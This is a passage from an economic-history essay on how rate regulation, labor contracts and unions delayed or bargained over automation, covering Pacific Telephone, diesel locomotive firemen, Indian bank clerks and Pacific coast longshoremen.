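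In June 1981, the commission adopted the 1984 deadline and the principle of a reward or penalty, and required a progress report every six months. It warned that it would "not tolerate further delay," but left the size of any penalty to later hearings. It is unclear whether Pacific met the deadline or paid a penalty.

Rate regulation can't be the whole reason for Pacific's slowness. The same commission regulated Pacific Gas and Electric, Southern California Edison and General Telephone, and all of them had teleprocessing or were installing it. Unlike them, Pacific belonged to the Bell System. The commission said in 1979 that Pacific had chosen to wait for a system developed inside Bell when it could have bought one from IBM or another outside firm.

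The commission had the power to slow the loss of these 2,200 jobs, but it ordered Pacific to cut them sooner than the company had planned. The opinion lists many participants in the case, including cities, hotels, retailers and alarm companies, but no union.

### From too little modernization to too much

Two months later, in *Decision 93367* (1981), the commission found that Pacific's modernization lagged behind that of other Bell companies in some important respects and that Pacific could catch up only if its revenues were high enough to attract investors. It raised Pacific's prices to bring in another $610.1 million a year and allowed the company to earn 12.91 percent on its capital, up from the 9.73 percent set in 1979. Interest rates had risen sharply in between, so the higher return was not necessarily more generous. Pacific planned to invest more than $2.9 billion a year in 1981 and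 1982. Where Pacific charged for local calls by distance and time, the typical household's bill rose by about 18 percent.

By 1985, the commission wanted customers to share the savings. Pacific Bell, as the company was called after the Bell System broke up in 1984, had asked for $492 million more a year. The commission instead cut the company's prices by $18.2 million, citing lower inflation and the labor that new technology had saved. "It is time for the ratepayer to start benefiting from this modernization," one commissioner said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PUC Rejects Pacific Bell Increase, Orders Rates Cut*.

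That December, the commission's staff argued that Pacific was careless in deciding what to modernize, the opposite of their 1979 complaint, and recommended a penalty of $43 million a year until the company improved. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Opinion Adopting Settlement on Modernization Issues in Phase III of Application 85-01-034* (1990) describes the long argument that followed.

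Pacific hired the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, which studied 132 projects and judged only five of them partly unreasonable. It estimated that Pacific had wasted about $20 million of the $3.5 billion it was authorized to spend. The staff hired SRI International, which looked at 40 of the same projects, thought that more than half might include uneconomic spending, and put the total at $172 million or more. Simply scaling up the waste each firm found in its sample to all the projects gives about $2 million for Arthur D. Little and about $17 million for SRI. The opinion doesn't explain why the firms' estimates are so much higher.

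In 1988, the staff asked for a one-time reduction of $700 million. The two sides settled the next year for $36 million a year over four years, worth about $120 million at the time, and the commission approved the deal in March 1990. Consumer groups objected that the amount was too small and that the settlement left the commission without the information it needed to judge the investments.

The settlement is weak evidence for the Averch-Johnson effect, since both sides settled partly to avoid a trial. But the case shows how hard it would be for a commission to pace automation machine by machine. Reviewing a few years of investment took more than four years, and two expert firms that examined some of the same projects disagreed by a factor of almost nine. A staff witness said one reason for settling was that the commission had never set a standard for deciding when an investment was uneconomic.

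### Price caps

In 1987, the US government's telecommunications policy agency called rate-of-return regulation "outmoded" and urged federal and state governments to change it (NTIA 1987). The main alternative was the price cap, which California adopted in October 1989. Under its plan, prices could rise each year by inflation minus 4.5 percentage points, so 5 percent inflation would allow a 0.5 percent increase. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Reward Efficient Phone Firms OKd by PUC*, the deduction was based on the assumption that labor-saving technology would cut costs by 4.5 percent every year. Consumer advocates feared that prices would fall less than under the old system.

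A price cap works like a long regulatory lag. Suppose there is no inflation and the large exchange, which starts with $70,000 in revenue, must cut its prices by 4.5 percent a year. If it keeps its operators, its costs stay at $70,000, and its owners are $3,150 short in the first year and about $9,000 short in the third. If it buys the machine, its costs fall to $60,000, and the owners are still slightly ahead in the third year. At the small exchange, the owners would bear the machine's whole $6,000 loss, because the commission no longer raises prices when the rate base grows. A price cap should therefore speed up useful automation and discourage wasteful automation.

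In *The Effect of Incentive Regulation on Infrastructure Modernization*, Greenstein, McMaster and Spiller (1995) tested whether the type of regulation affected how quickly telephone companies installed new equipment. They tracked fiber-optic cable and related digital equipment at all the large local telephone companies in the United States after the breakup of Bell, and compared each company's investment with the regulation it faced, accounting for differences in population and local economic conditions. Companies under price caps installed more of this equipment than companies under earnings sharing, in which a company gives customers part of any profit above a set level. Price caps also worked less well when a state combined them with earnings sharing, as California's 1989 plan did. This fits the lag argument, since a company that must share its profits keeps less of what it saves.

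A state that wanted to modernize quickly might have been more likely both to adopt price caps and to encourage investment in other ways, a problem that affects other comparisons between states too.

It is also better evidence about the pace of investment than about the replacement of workers. Fiber-optic cable lets a company offer more services, but it doesn't do an operator's job. A follow-up study, *Estimating the Welfare Effects of Digital Infrastructure* (Greenstein and Spiller, 1996), assumed that digital equipment increased demand and left operating costs unchanged, because most of it had little effect on the cost of providing service. The study found that returns on the same kind of investment differed from place to place, in large part because of politics and regulation.

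## Why did firemen stay on diesel locomotives for decades?

A diesel locomotive has no fire to feed, but American railroads still employed about 20,000 firemen in 1970, according to Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), a panel President Nixon appointed to investigate the dispute over their jobs. The main reason was a contract that the firemen's union won in 1937, when very few diesels were running. A railroad could change it only with the union's consent or after a long legal procedure that could end in a national strike. The contract delayed the labor savings, but it doesn't seem to have delayed the diesel much. Railroads had replaced nearly all their steam engines before they seriously tried to remove the firemen.

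### What the diesel left of the job

On a hand-fired steam locomotive, the fireman mainly shoveled coal. Between spells of shoveling, he called out signals to the engineer, watched the track and checked the train on curves. With mechanical stokers and oil burners, he adjusted valves instead of shoveling, which left more time to keep a lookout. Emergency Board No. 70, an earlier presidential panel, described these duties in its *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1949). At the end of 1947, the major railroads still owned 12,575 hand-fired locomotives, nearly a third of their fleet.

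The diesel removed the fuel work, but someone had to inspect its engines, which sat in a room behind the cab, during the trip. The union's witnesses told the 1949 board that inspections took about 30 percent of the running time, while the railroads' witnesses put the figure substantially lower. Firemen had no exclusive claim to the task. Some early diesel passenger trains ran with an engineer alone in the cab and a mechanic in the engine room, and their safety and punctuality were satisfactory.

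The railroads therefore faced a smaller version of Bell's problem with its operators. A machine had taken over a worker's main task, and the company needed someone else to do the rest. On freight trains the obvious candidate was the head brakeman, who usually rode in the cab. On passenger trains only the engineer and the fireman were in the cab, and in the disputes of the 1960s the railroads agreed to keep the fireman.

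### A contract signed before most of the diesels arrived

Some railroads planned to run their first diesel passenger trains without firemen. The firemen's union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen, responded by signing agreements with individual railroads from 1933 onward. On February 28, 1937, it reached a National Diesel Agreement with nearly all the railroads. The agreement required a fireman on every diesel that pulled a streamlined or main-line through passenger train, and on every other diesel with more than 90,000 pounds on its driving wheels.

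The union's president told its local leaders that the 1937 agreement would create only about 230 jobs immediately and mattered mainly because of the locomotives still to come. The railroads may have signed because they gave up very little at the time. Emergency Board No. 154 admitted in its *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1963) that it did not know what, if anything, the railroads had received in return.

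For the next thirteen years, the unions argued that diesels needed larger crews than steam engines. The firemen wanted a second fireman to look after the engine room, and the engineers' union wanted an assistant engineer. The railroads estimated that the second fireman would have added more than $40 million a year to their wage bill. That would have made diesels more expensive to run and might have kept some steam engines in service longer. Emergency boards in 1943 and 1949 rejected most of these demands, though the 1943 board allowed for an extra fireman on fast passenger trains in some conditions.

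The 1949 board also explained why the railroads could afford to keep the first fireman. Diesels cost less to fuel, spent more time in service and pulled heavier trains at higher average speeds. The railroads had made these gains, the board noted, "without eliminating any of the jobs of the locomotive operating crew." Diesels were worth adopting even with no saving on the fireman's wage. The National Diesel Agreement of May 17, 1950, changed the 1937 terms only slightly.

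By 1956 the railroads ran almost entirely on diesels and were losing traffic to other kinds of transport. They proposed to decide for themselves when to use a fireman, then withdrew the proposal in exchange for a three-year moratorium. Emergency Board No. 177 describes it as a moratorium on wage demands. *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company*, a 1967 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, describes it as one on changes to work rules. It probably covered both. The railroads gained three years of predictable wages but kept the firemen.

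### Who would watch the track?

The railroads and the unions disagreed less than their public statements suggested. According to Emergency Board No. 154, the railroads accepted that most of a freight fireman's work was necessary. Someone had to watch the left side of the track, confirm signals with the engineer and deal with faults in the locomotive. But the railroads argued that other crew members could do all this without danger or excessive work. The unions had implied that a significant number of daylight jobs in yards and on branch lines could be cut.

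The firemen's case was that they were needed when others were too busy to help. In 1949 their union argued that a head brakeman's own duties kept him from being a proper lookout and that he lacked a fireman's training. If the engineer collapsed, someone had to take over at once. By 1970 the union was also presenting medical testimony on the stress of working without a fireman, and warning of a shortage of engineers, since railroads filled that job by promoting firemen.

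The railroads replied that an engineer could see far better from a diesel cab than from a steam engine, and that most diesels had a device to apply the brakes if he let go of the controls. The 1949 board had some doubts about the device, but it found that diesels had a better safety record than steam engines. Nearly all diesels carried a fireman, however, so that record can't show whether a diesel was safer with one or without one.

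The best evidence on whether diesels needed firemen for safety came after 1964, when railroads began running thousands of crews without them. The union offered statistical analysis linking the reduction to a rise in accidents, and the railroads offered figures showing little or no connection. Emergency Board No. 177 did not find the union's evidence strong enough to change the conclusion of every earlier neutral panel, that freight and yard diesels needed firemen only in rare conditions.

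A joint study had split, with the two railroad members and the engineers' member supporting the removal of firemen and the firemen's member refusing to sign. The engineers' support seems to carry some weight because they had to work alone, but their union also had a financial interest. In July 1964 it had won an extra $1.50 a day for engineers who worked without a fireman (National Mediation Board, 1964).

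### How the Railway Labor Act delayed a change

The Railway Labor Act of 1926 sets out what must happen before a railroad changes a contract or a union strikes over one. The National Mediation Board (1963), the federal agency that mediates rail and airline disputes, described the steps:

| Step | What happens | How long the old rules stay in force |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | One side proposes a change in writing, at least 30 days ahead, and talks begin within those 30 days | Throughout the talks and for 10 days afterward |
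| Mediation | Either side asks the Board for help, or the Board offers it | As long as the Board keeps the case |
| Offer of arbitration | The Board urges both sides to accept a binding decision, which either may refuse | 30 days after the Board declares that mediation has failed |
| Emergency board | If a strike threatens essential transportation, the president may appoint a panel to investigate and recommend terms | 30 days for the report and 30 days after it |
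| Self-help | The railroad may impose its change, and the union may strike | No further protection |

The fixed waiting periods add up to about four months, but mediation has no deadline, and either side can go to court. The freeze also favors whichever side prefers the existing rules, which in 1959 was the firemen.

On November 2 of that year, with the moratorium over, the railroads gave notice that they wanted to end the 1950 agreement. The firemen's union replied with a proposal to put firemen on more trains. In 1960 both sides agreed to let a presidential commission study the problem. The commission worked for 13 months, held 96 days of hearings and produced more than 15,000 pages of transcript. In February 1962 it recommended most of what the railroads wanted on firemen. The railroads accepted the report, and the unions rejected it.

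Mediation began that May and had failed by July, after the unions declined arbitration. The railroads announced new rules for August, and the unions sued. In March 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that both sides had satisfied the Act, which left the railroads free to impose their rules and the unions free to strike. President Kennedy appointed Emergency Board No. 154 in April. When its recommendations did not produce a settlement, he proposed that Supreme Court Justice Arthur Goldberg decide the dispute, but the unions refused.

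### Congress orders arbitration

On July 22, 1963, Kennedy asked Congress to let the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, set temporary work rules. Congress preferred a one-time panel, partly to avoid setting a precedent. The law Kennedy signed on August 28 banned strikes and lockouts over the dispute for 180 days. It sent the use of firemen and the size of the rest of the crew to a seven-member board. The railroads and the unions each had two members, and the other three were neutral. The board had 90 days to decide, and its decision could bind the parties for at most two years. Emergency Board No. 177 called this the first time Congress had ordered compulsory arbitration to prevent a national rail strike.

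The result was Award 282, issued on November 26, 1963. The three neutral members and the two railroad members formed the majority. The neutrals thought firemen did useful work and rejected the claim that railroads paid them to do nothing. But they agreed with the presidential commission that the work was not essential enough to justify a fireman on every freight and yard diesel.

Under the award, each railroad could list the freight and yard crews that it thought needed no fireman. It made a separate list for each seniority district, the area where a man's years of service counted when he bid for a job. The union had 30 days to choose up to 10 percent of the crews on each list to keep their firemen, and nobody could challenge its choices. The railroad could then remove firemen from the rest, except on yard engines without a working dead-man control, a device that stops the locomotive when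 the engineer lets go. Railroads could update the lists every three months.

What happened to a fireman depended on his years of service, as the D.C. Circuit and the federal trial court in Washington explained:

| Years of service | Treatment under Award 282 |
|---|---|
| Less than two | Dismissal with severance pay, in some cases six months' wages |
| Two to ten | A job as a fireman until the railroad offered a comparable one |
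| More than ten | A job as a fireman until death, retirement or resignation |

Suppose a district has 100 crews, each with a fireman. The union keeps firemen on 10 crews, and 40 of the 100 firemen have enough seniority to stay. Ten of them fill the posts the union chose, and the other 30 work in posts the railroad would rather close. The remaining 60 posts disappear immediately, while those 30 disappear only as men retire or leave. The award allows a 90 percent cut in this district, but because of protected seniority, a third of that cut happens only through attrition.

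The national result was close to this example. The railroads removed about 18,000 posts. Emergency Board No. 177 puts that at roughly 60 percent of the posts the award covered, which implies a total of about 30,000. The cuts did not begin until May 7, 1964, because the unions challenged the law and the award in court and the railroads agreed to wait for the outcome. The firemen's part of the award expired at the end of March 1966. Over those 23 months, the railroads removed nearly 800 posts a month.

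According to the D.C. Circuit, the railroads paid about $36 million in separation benefits and found comparable jobs for only 1,200 former firemen. Protection varied with length of service, from a job for life for a man with eleven years to a separation payment for a man with one.

### What came back in 1966

The award could last no more than two years, and Congress had not specified what would happen afterward. The union believed the 1950 agreement would return in full, and the railroads believed they could keep the smaller crews. The D.C. Circuit later observed that both sides had spent the two years thinking about this question instead of bargaining. When the award expired, the firemen struck twelve railroads to enforce their view, and a judge ended the strike within days.

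In the 1967 *Akron* ruling, the appeals court decided that the award had created a "new plateau" of work rules. The award had expired, but its rules stayed in force because the Railway Labor Act preserves existing rules until someone changes them through the required steps. The same requirement had protected firemen's posts before 1963. Now it preserved the railroads' cuts, along with the permanent jobs that some firemen had won under the award.

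The court did not let the railroads cut further, however, because the procedure for listing crews had expired with the award. If the union had chosen to keep a fireman on a particular crew, the railroad had to replace him when he retired or died. New runs had never been listed, so the 1950 agreement still applied to them and required a fireman. The judges acknowledged that this might bring back the old practice, but saw no other way to read the award.

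The rule had the odd result that a railroad could run a 1965 train without a fireman but needed one for a similar service started in 1967. The railroads and the union argued for years about what counted as new. In *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe* (1971), the D.C. Circuit held that a harvest train that had run without a fireman in the summer of 1965 was not new when it returned in 1966, although it had not been running on the day the award expired. A new operation needed a fireman even if the railroad ran no more trains than before. Modest changes to a schedule or route did not make a run new, but a railroad couldn't avoid the requirement by presenting a new run as a change to an old one.

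Rules like these discourage a railroad, at least slightly, from starting new services but don't affect its existing ones. They also gave the union a reason to hold out, since every new run added a fireman's job.

### State full-crew laws

In some states, full-crew laws also set the minimum number of workers on a train. Arkansas passed such laws in 1907 and 1913. The Supreme Court ruled in 1966 that these laws took priority over the federal award, so a railroad could still have to carry a fireman in Arkansas whom the federal panel considered unnecessary. In *Bangor & Aroostook Railroad v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen* (1966), the District Court for the District of Columbia therefore counted the posts these laws required among those that a railroad had to keep filled.

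These laws gave the unions further protection, and the railroads asked voters to remove it. California's voters approved a measure in 1964 that let railroads follow federal awards on crew size, and Washington State's voters repealed their freight-crew law in 1966. Under the appeals court's ruling, a railroad that had only been waiting for a delivery of dead-man controls when the award expired could still drop its firemen later, but one that state law had barred from using the award probably had to bargain for the change, even if that law was no longer in force.

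### From five men to two

In January 1969 the firemen's union merged with three others, including the main brakemen's union, to form the United Transportation Union. Before the merger, any plan to combine the firemen's and brakemen's jobs would have moved members from one union to the other. The new union could accept a combined job without losing members to a rival.

By June 1970 a mediator had won agreement on most of a plan for this combined job, but the talks collapsed over portable radios. Some crews received special payments for carrying them, and the railroads wanted the settlement to cover radios too. The union struck three railroads on July 7, and Nixon appointed Emergency Board No. 177 the same day.

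The board recommended the plan the two sides had nearly accepted. Railroads would hire no more firemen, those already working would keep their jobs, and the post would disappear through attrition. Men whom Award 282 had pushed into worse jobs would get one chance to choose again, in order of seniority. The union would promise not to oppose the repeal of full-crew laws.

Compulsory arbitration let the railroads eliminate 18,000 posts in less than two years, and the union never got them back. The board thought arbitration had failed because the award had become "a battleground for litigation," but that seems too harsh if the aim was to remove unnecessary posts. Still, arbitration did not settle the dispute, and the union had less reason to compromise once it knew that the decision would expire. The railroads and the United Transportation Union signed a national agreement on July 19, 1972, which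 let the freight fireman's job disappear largely by attrition. This was 35 years after the first National Diesel Agreement and almost 13 years after the railroads' 1959 notice.

Removing the fireman typically cut a freight crew from five to four: an engineer, a conductor and two brakemen. Award 282 had set no national number for brakemen. Each railroad had to negotiate with its unions locally, and a three-member panel would decide if they failed to agree. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, local agreements removed one brakeman from many trains, usually in exchange for extra pay and protection for the men already employed. Another round in the early 1990s removed the second brakeman from most of those trains, leaving the engineer and the conductor, a crew size that federal regulators have since argued about.

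### Canada settled sooner

Canada faced the same question a little earlier. The Canadian Pacific Railway wanted to stop using firemen on its freight and yard diesels, and its firemen went on strike in January 1957. The government ended the strike by appointing a royal commission, an independent public inquiry, under Supreme Court justice Roy Kellock. The commission concluded that these locomotives did not need firemen. The union struck again in May 1958, but only for a few days. The settlement protected men with established seniority and let the company stop replacing the rest.

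The Canadian dispute took about sixteen months from the first strike to the settlement. In the United States, a presidential commission reached a similar conclusion in 1962, but a lasting agreement took another ten years. Neither commission's advice was binding, so legal force can't explain the difference. The number of parties probably mattered more. Kellock dealt with one railway and one union, while the American dispute involved nearly 200 railroads and five unions, as well as state laws that a national agreement could not change.

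The Canadian railway could plan for a smaller workforce sooner, but it had to wait for the protected men to leave. The American railroads waited much longer for a final agreement, but they closed most of the posts that Award 282 covered within two years, partly because the award fully protected only men with more than ten years of service.

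## When did unions bargain over machines instead of blocking them?

Whether a union got a deal over machines seems to have depended mostly on whether the employer needed something only the union could give. The firemen's union defended its contract for 35 years before it accepted job cuts through attrition. Some other unions made a deal much sooner. In 1960, longshoremen on the Pacific coast agreed to let employers install labor-saving machinery in return for a $29 million fund and a promise of no layoffs. Indian bank clerks agreed in 1983 to let banks use computers, but only for certain jobs and mostly in cities. New England's telephone operators won a strike in 1919 but never got a comparable deal from Bell.

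### Did the 1919 strike bring the dial telephone?

On April 15, 1919, about 8,000 telephone operators went on strike across every New England state except Connecticut. The federal government had taken control of the telephone system during the war, and Postmaster General Albert Burleson refused to discuss a new contract or let the company negotiate one. Hunter (1919) reported in *The Telephone Strike* that telephone service stopped for six days, except for a small emergency service for police and fire.

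The company brought in replacements from other cities, but cab drivers and hotel workers refused to take them anywhere, the historian Sarah Deutsch told GBH, a Boston public broadcaster. Burleson gave way, and after two days of talks the operators won a raise, a change to their split shifts and a guarantee of their right to organize, according to Mass Moments' *Telephone Operators Strike*.

According to Mass Moments, the strike led the company to reduce its dependence on operators, and dial followed within a few years. Solidarities' *Labor Unions and Telephone Operators* (2007) cites the historian Stephen Norwood as saying that Bell introduced dial to break the union and keep labor costs down. But in 1917, two years before the strike, AT&T had already advised installing dial.

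City size explains the order of the conversions to dial much better than the strike does. If the strike had sped up an existing plan, New England should have been among the first places to convert, but Bell's early dial offices opened in Norfolk, Omaha, Dallas and New York. AT&T's chief engineer described the new equipment in Bell Telephone News (1920), a company magazine, under the title "Machine Switching for the Bell System," which doesn't sound like a response to one region's labor troubles. Managers elsewhere may still have drawn a lesson from the strike.

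The more convincing link between the union and the machine is the raise, which made operators more expensive to keep.

### The operators lose in 1923

The telephone operators' union expected dial service. Its leader, Julia O'Connor, discussed "the automatic" in the first issue of its journal, and the union told operators that companies would need them for at least another generation, according to Through the Hourglass, a history blog. That forecast was fair, since 40 percent of Bell's telephones still had no dial service in 1940. The union opposed dial anyway, arguing that subscribers couldn't dial their own numbers. If it failed to stop dial, it wanted shorter hours to spread the remaining work, according to Solidarities.

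In the summer of 1923 several thousand New England operators struck for a seven-hour day instead of eight and $5 more a week. *Phone Girls in Grim Fight Against the Bell Combine* (Simons 1923) gives the existing scale as $11 a week for a student, rising to $22 after about five and a half years. At the top of the scale, $27 a week for seven-hour days would have raised hourly labor cost by 40 percent. If the cost of dial equipment stayed the same, it would have broken even on about 29 percent fewer calls, so the union's remedy for unemployment would have made dial profitable in smaller exchanges.

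This time the company refused to negotiate or go to arbitration. It brought in replacements by taxi under police protection. O'Connor had recently revoked the charter of the main Boston local, and many Boston operators stayed at work. The city's Central Labor Union promised to raise $50,000, but by the fourth week Boston's unions had sent about $3,000. The company rejected the strikers' offer to drop their demands if they could all have their jobs back.

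Solidarities describes this as a strike over dial. Simons, who wrote during the strike, lists only pay and hours as demands, but he suspected that Bell wanted the union gone before displaced operators could ask for money to live on while they learned another trade. He was hardly neutral, since his newspaper belonged to the Workers Party, which was Communist, but unions elsewhere later won the kind of deal he described. The company defeated the strikers by using other operators, not dial.

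### Indian bank clerks ration the computer

The Indian bank unions reached a settlement on machines before most banks had any. After the government nationalized 14 large banks in 1969, the industry grew from about 9,000 branches to 45,700 in fourteen years. It did this mostly by hiring, and the number of employees rose from 220,000 in 1969 to 594,000 in 1980. The Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee on Mechanisation in Banking Industry* (1984) called the industry "completely insulated from mechanisation," with only the State Bank of India using even simple mechanical aids on a large scale. More than a third of branches were seriously late in balancing their books.

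In September 1983 the Indian Banks' Association, which bargained for the employers, signed an agreement with the All India Bank Employees' Association. A second settlement followed in March 1987. The Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee on Computerisation in Banks* (1989) sets out the terms:

| | September 1983 | March 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger machines in branches | Allowed for six kinds of work, such as savings accounts and payroll | One kind of work per machine, with no connection to other machines and at most 256 kilobytes of memory |
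| Villages and small towns | Almost none, except in branches with more than 15 clerks or for management information | None |
| Ceiling on ledger machines | No national total | 3,500 by September 1987 and 5,700 by September 1989 |
| Large computers | One per bank in each city, no more powerful than the central bank's own | Not covered |
| Staff | No dismissals, and displaced workers stay in the same city or town | 350 rupees a month extra for machine operators |

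A ledger machine was a small computer on which a clerk recorded transactions in customers' accounts. The 1987 settlement also set each machine's workload at about 400 vouchers a day for current accounts or 2,200 savings accounts, so a bank couldn't increase a machine's output by making the clerk work faster.

The no-dismissal clause probably cost the banks little. Deposits and credit were growing by about 17 percent a year in the late 1980s, so a bank could move a displaced clerk to other work. Both settlements let an individual bank go further if its own union agreed.

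### How much did the settlements slow the banks?

The central bank's 1984 committee worked within the first agreement but still planned for 30,000 ledger machines by the end of 1989. The results were far below the plan in branches, though not only there:

| | Planned for 1985–1989 | Installed by September 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger machines in branches | 30,000 | 4,776 |
| Computers in regional offices | 300 | 233 |
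| Mainframes in head offices | about 25 | 2 |

The 1987 ceiling cut the target for branch machines from about 30,000 to 5,700, so the unions clearly mattered. But the banks hadn't installed all the machines they were allowed, and only 3,409 of the installed machines were in live use. The Reserve Bank of India lists cramped branches, power shortages, unreliable backup supplies and a lack of suitable software as obstacles. In the mid-1980s barely half a dozen suppliers served the banks. Without the ceiling, the banks would probably have installed more machines, but far fewer than 30,000.

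The mainframes are the best evidence that the unions weren't the only source of delay. The 1983 agreement allowed each bank one large computer in a city, which was all its head office needed. But a committee spent 1985 writing specifications, a second group reported in 1987, and a third then tested suppliers' machines. Only two banks had a mainframe by September 1989, and one of them had imported it before the tests were finished.

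The ceiling on the number of machines ran only to September 1989. That November, a second central bank committee recommended moving to online systems that would update accounts with each transaction, starting with the 2,000 to 2,500 busiest branches. By March 1993 banks had 6,249 ledger machines, more than the old ceiling, according to the Reserve Bank of India (1993), but had begun full computerization at only 28 branches. A fully computerized branch would have broken the 1987 rule that each machine stand alone, so by then either the rule had lapsed or some banks had negotiated exceptions.

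Banks added fewer than 1,500 machines in the three and a half years after the ceiling ended, perhaps because single-purpose ledger machines were already out of date. The central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, kept pressing for more automation. Its *Committees on Computerisation* (1998) lists six committees and working groups between 1982 and 1995, whose focus moved from sorting cheques to electronic payments.

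### Did Saturday closing produce the cash machine?

One explanation for Britain's first cash machines is that bank staff wanted Saturdays off, so banks needed another way to hand out money. If this is right, a union sped up the adoption of a machine without bargaining over it. The union would also have had little reason to object, because a cash dispenser that works when the branch is shut takes little work from counter clerks.

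The evidence that union demands for shorter bank hours led to the cash machine is thin. Barclays' *From the archives* (2017) traces the machine to John Shepherd-Barron, a manager at the banknote printer De La Rue, who couldn't cash a cheque because his bank had already closed on a Saturday morning. In this account, the motive was a customer's frustration with short hours rather than a union's demand for them. The account should also be treated with some caution, because Batiz-Lazo and Reid (2008) complain in *Evidence from the Patent Record on the Development of Cash Dispensing Technology* that histories of the machine repeat common wisdom about its origins.

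The timing also points to a wider cause. Barclays started its first machine in Enfield, north London, on June 27, 1967. A Swedish machine began working in Uppsala two days later, and a third design, by Chubb and Smith Industries, appeared within weeks, according to *The ATM at 50* (Batiz-Lazo, 2017). Saturday closing in Britain can't explain the Swedish machine. Staff pressure may have made British banks more willing to buy dispensers, but several firms were already building them.

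### A price for merging railroads

American railroad unions got a national agreement on job losses in 1936, a year before the firemen's diesel contract. It applied only when two or more railroads combined their facilities or operations, although Time's *Dismissal Pay* reported it as a deal about "technological improvements." A single railroad that replaced its steam engines owed nothing under it. The agreement matters here because it replaced a ban on cutting jobs with a requirement to pay for cutting them.

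In 1933 Congress passed an emergency law that encouraged railroads to consolidate but forbade them to employ fewer people as a result than they had in May 1933. Almost no consolidation took place. The unions then backed a bill with severe compensation terms, and it seemed likely to pass. President Roosevelt urged the railroads and unions to settle, and they signed the Washington Job Protection Agreement on May 21, 1936.

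A worker who kept a job at lower pay received the difference for up to five years. Railroads also paid moving costs and made up losses on the sale of a house. Someone who lost a job could choose between a lump sum and monthly payments, and the monthly payments were worth far more to long-serving workers:

| Years of service | Lump sum | Monthly payments | Total of the monthly payments |
|---|---|---|---|
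| 1 | 3 months' pay | 60% of pay for 6 months | 3.6 months' pay |
| 5 | 12 months' pay | 60% of pay for 3 years | 21.6 months' pay |
| 15 or more | 12 months' pay | 60% of pay for 5 years | 36 months' pay |

Railroads had to give 90 days' notice and negotiate over how to carry out the merger, with binding arbitration if the talks failed. The union could shape the change and collect compensation but not stop the merger.

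Regulators soon applied similar terms to railroads that had not agreed to them. In 1938 the Interstate Commerce Commission approved a lease that would lead to 49 layoffs and 20 transfers, but it required the same level of protection for the workers. It expected the protection to cost $290,000 over five years and the lease to save at least $500,000. Workers would therefore receive about 58 percent of the savings for five years, and the railroad would keep all of the savings after that. The Supreme Court upheld these terms in 1939 (Griffin 2017, *The Small Book of Railroad Employee Protections*). The Court observed that about three-quarters of the savings from consolidation came from labor.

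In 1940 Congress required railroads to protect workers affected by mergers for four years. The law's drafters had considered forbidding any merger that cost jobs, but that would have brought back the 1933 freeze. The four years began when the Commission approved a merger, even if workers lost their jobs later, so a railroad that waited a year before closing an office paid for only three years. This became a clear problem in New Orleans, where a new passenger terminal would need only 680 of the 1,032 affected employees and might take five years to finish. The Supreme Court ruled in 1950 that the Commission could require longer protection, and in 1952 the Commission did.

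Other agreements extended the idea beyond mergers. One for railroad shop workers, reproduced by the machinists' union (IAM, 2006), applied the five-year pay guarantee to other changes in operations. For projects that receive federal money, the Federal Railroad Administration (2022) set protection at up to six years, but no longer than the worker had been employed, and still used the 1936 agreement to calculate length of service.

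### Longshoremen sell their work rules

The Pacific longshoremen's union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, bargained over machines. Its contract rules made loading a ship slow. Cargo arriving by truck had to go onto the pier and then onto another pallet before going aboard. Crews usually had eight men at each hatch, the opening into the ship's hold, with four working while four rested. The rules limited loads of many kinds of cargo to 2,100 pounds.

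The employers had been offering to share the gains from machinery since the early 1950s, but the two sides couldn't agree on what the employers would get in return or how much they would pay. Under a 1959 contract, the employers paid $1.5 million into a fund for the first year, and the union allowed new machines but no cuts in gang size while talks continued. On October 18, 1960, they reached a full agreement, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1966) describes in detail.

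The union gave up double handling and most of the limit on loads, and accepted a minimum of four men in the hold instead of eight, with more men for cargo moved by hand. Employers could install labor-saving machinery without union opposition. In return they would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, for a total of $29 million including the earlier $1.5 million. Nobody would lose a job to the machines, and the union kept the right to challenge unsafe work or speedups of individual workers.

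At least $11 million of the fund was for a wage guarantee. If machines or new methods cut the average work in a port below 140 hours over four weeks, eligible men could draw up to $400 for that period, less other income. The guarantee did not cover work lost because shipping had declined. Most of the rest paid for retirement. A man with 25 years' service received $7,920 at 65, or $220 a month for three years if he left between 62 and 65. At the 1960 basic wage of $2.82 an hour and 35 hours a week, the $7,920 was about a year and a half's pay.

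The price of $5 million a year looks modest. A 1962 contract covered about 17,000 workers, so it came to roughly $290 each, less than 6 percent of basic pay at 35 hours a week. The feared surplus of workers may not have appeared, since in 1965 the employers were asking for changes to days off and vacations to make sure they had a full workforce.

### What the employer had to buy

The longshoremen's consent was valuable because an employer couldn't easily get a ship unloaded without them. One union bargained for nearly the whole coast, and only registered men could get regular work. The guarantee covered only fully registered men with at least three years' standing, which left out casual dockworkers. Bell's operators had no comparable control over who could do their job, and in 1923 the company put other women at the switchboards.

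The ability to stop the service was not enough by itself to win a bargain over machines. The 1919 operators had it and used it to improve pay and hours, which left the company free to install whatever it liked. A successful strike also gives an employer another reason to want a machine. The longshore agreement addressed this by letting employers cut their contributions by up to $13,650, about a day's share of the yearly payment, for each day of a stoppage that broke the contract. The railroad unions got their deal without a strike, after a bill in Congress led the companies to negotiate.

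Bargaining also required gains that employers could share with workers. The savings from the 1938 railroad lease could cover five years of payments to its workers and still leave a surplus. At a small telephone exchange like Los Banos, dial may have saved too little to fund any severance plan. In the Indian banks, growth helped make a bargain possible because expanding banks could promise to keep everyone.

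Even a union with all of these advantages may refuse to give up jobs for a share of the savings. The diesel firemen, like the longshoremen, had a strong contract and a credible strike threat, and the railroads had large savings to offer. But the longshoremen's union would still represent the men who worked the new machines, while the firemen's union would have been bargaining away the only job most of its members held.

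## Did railway regulators speed automation or hold it back?

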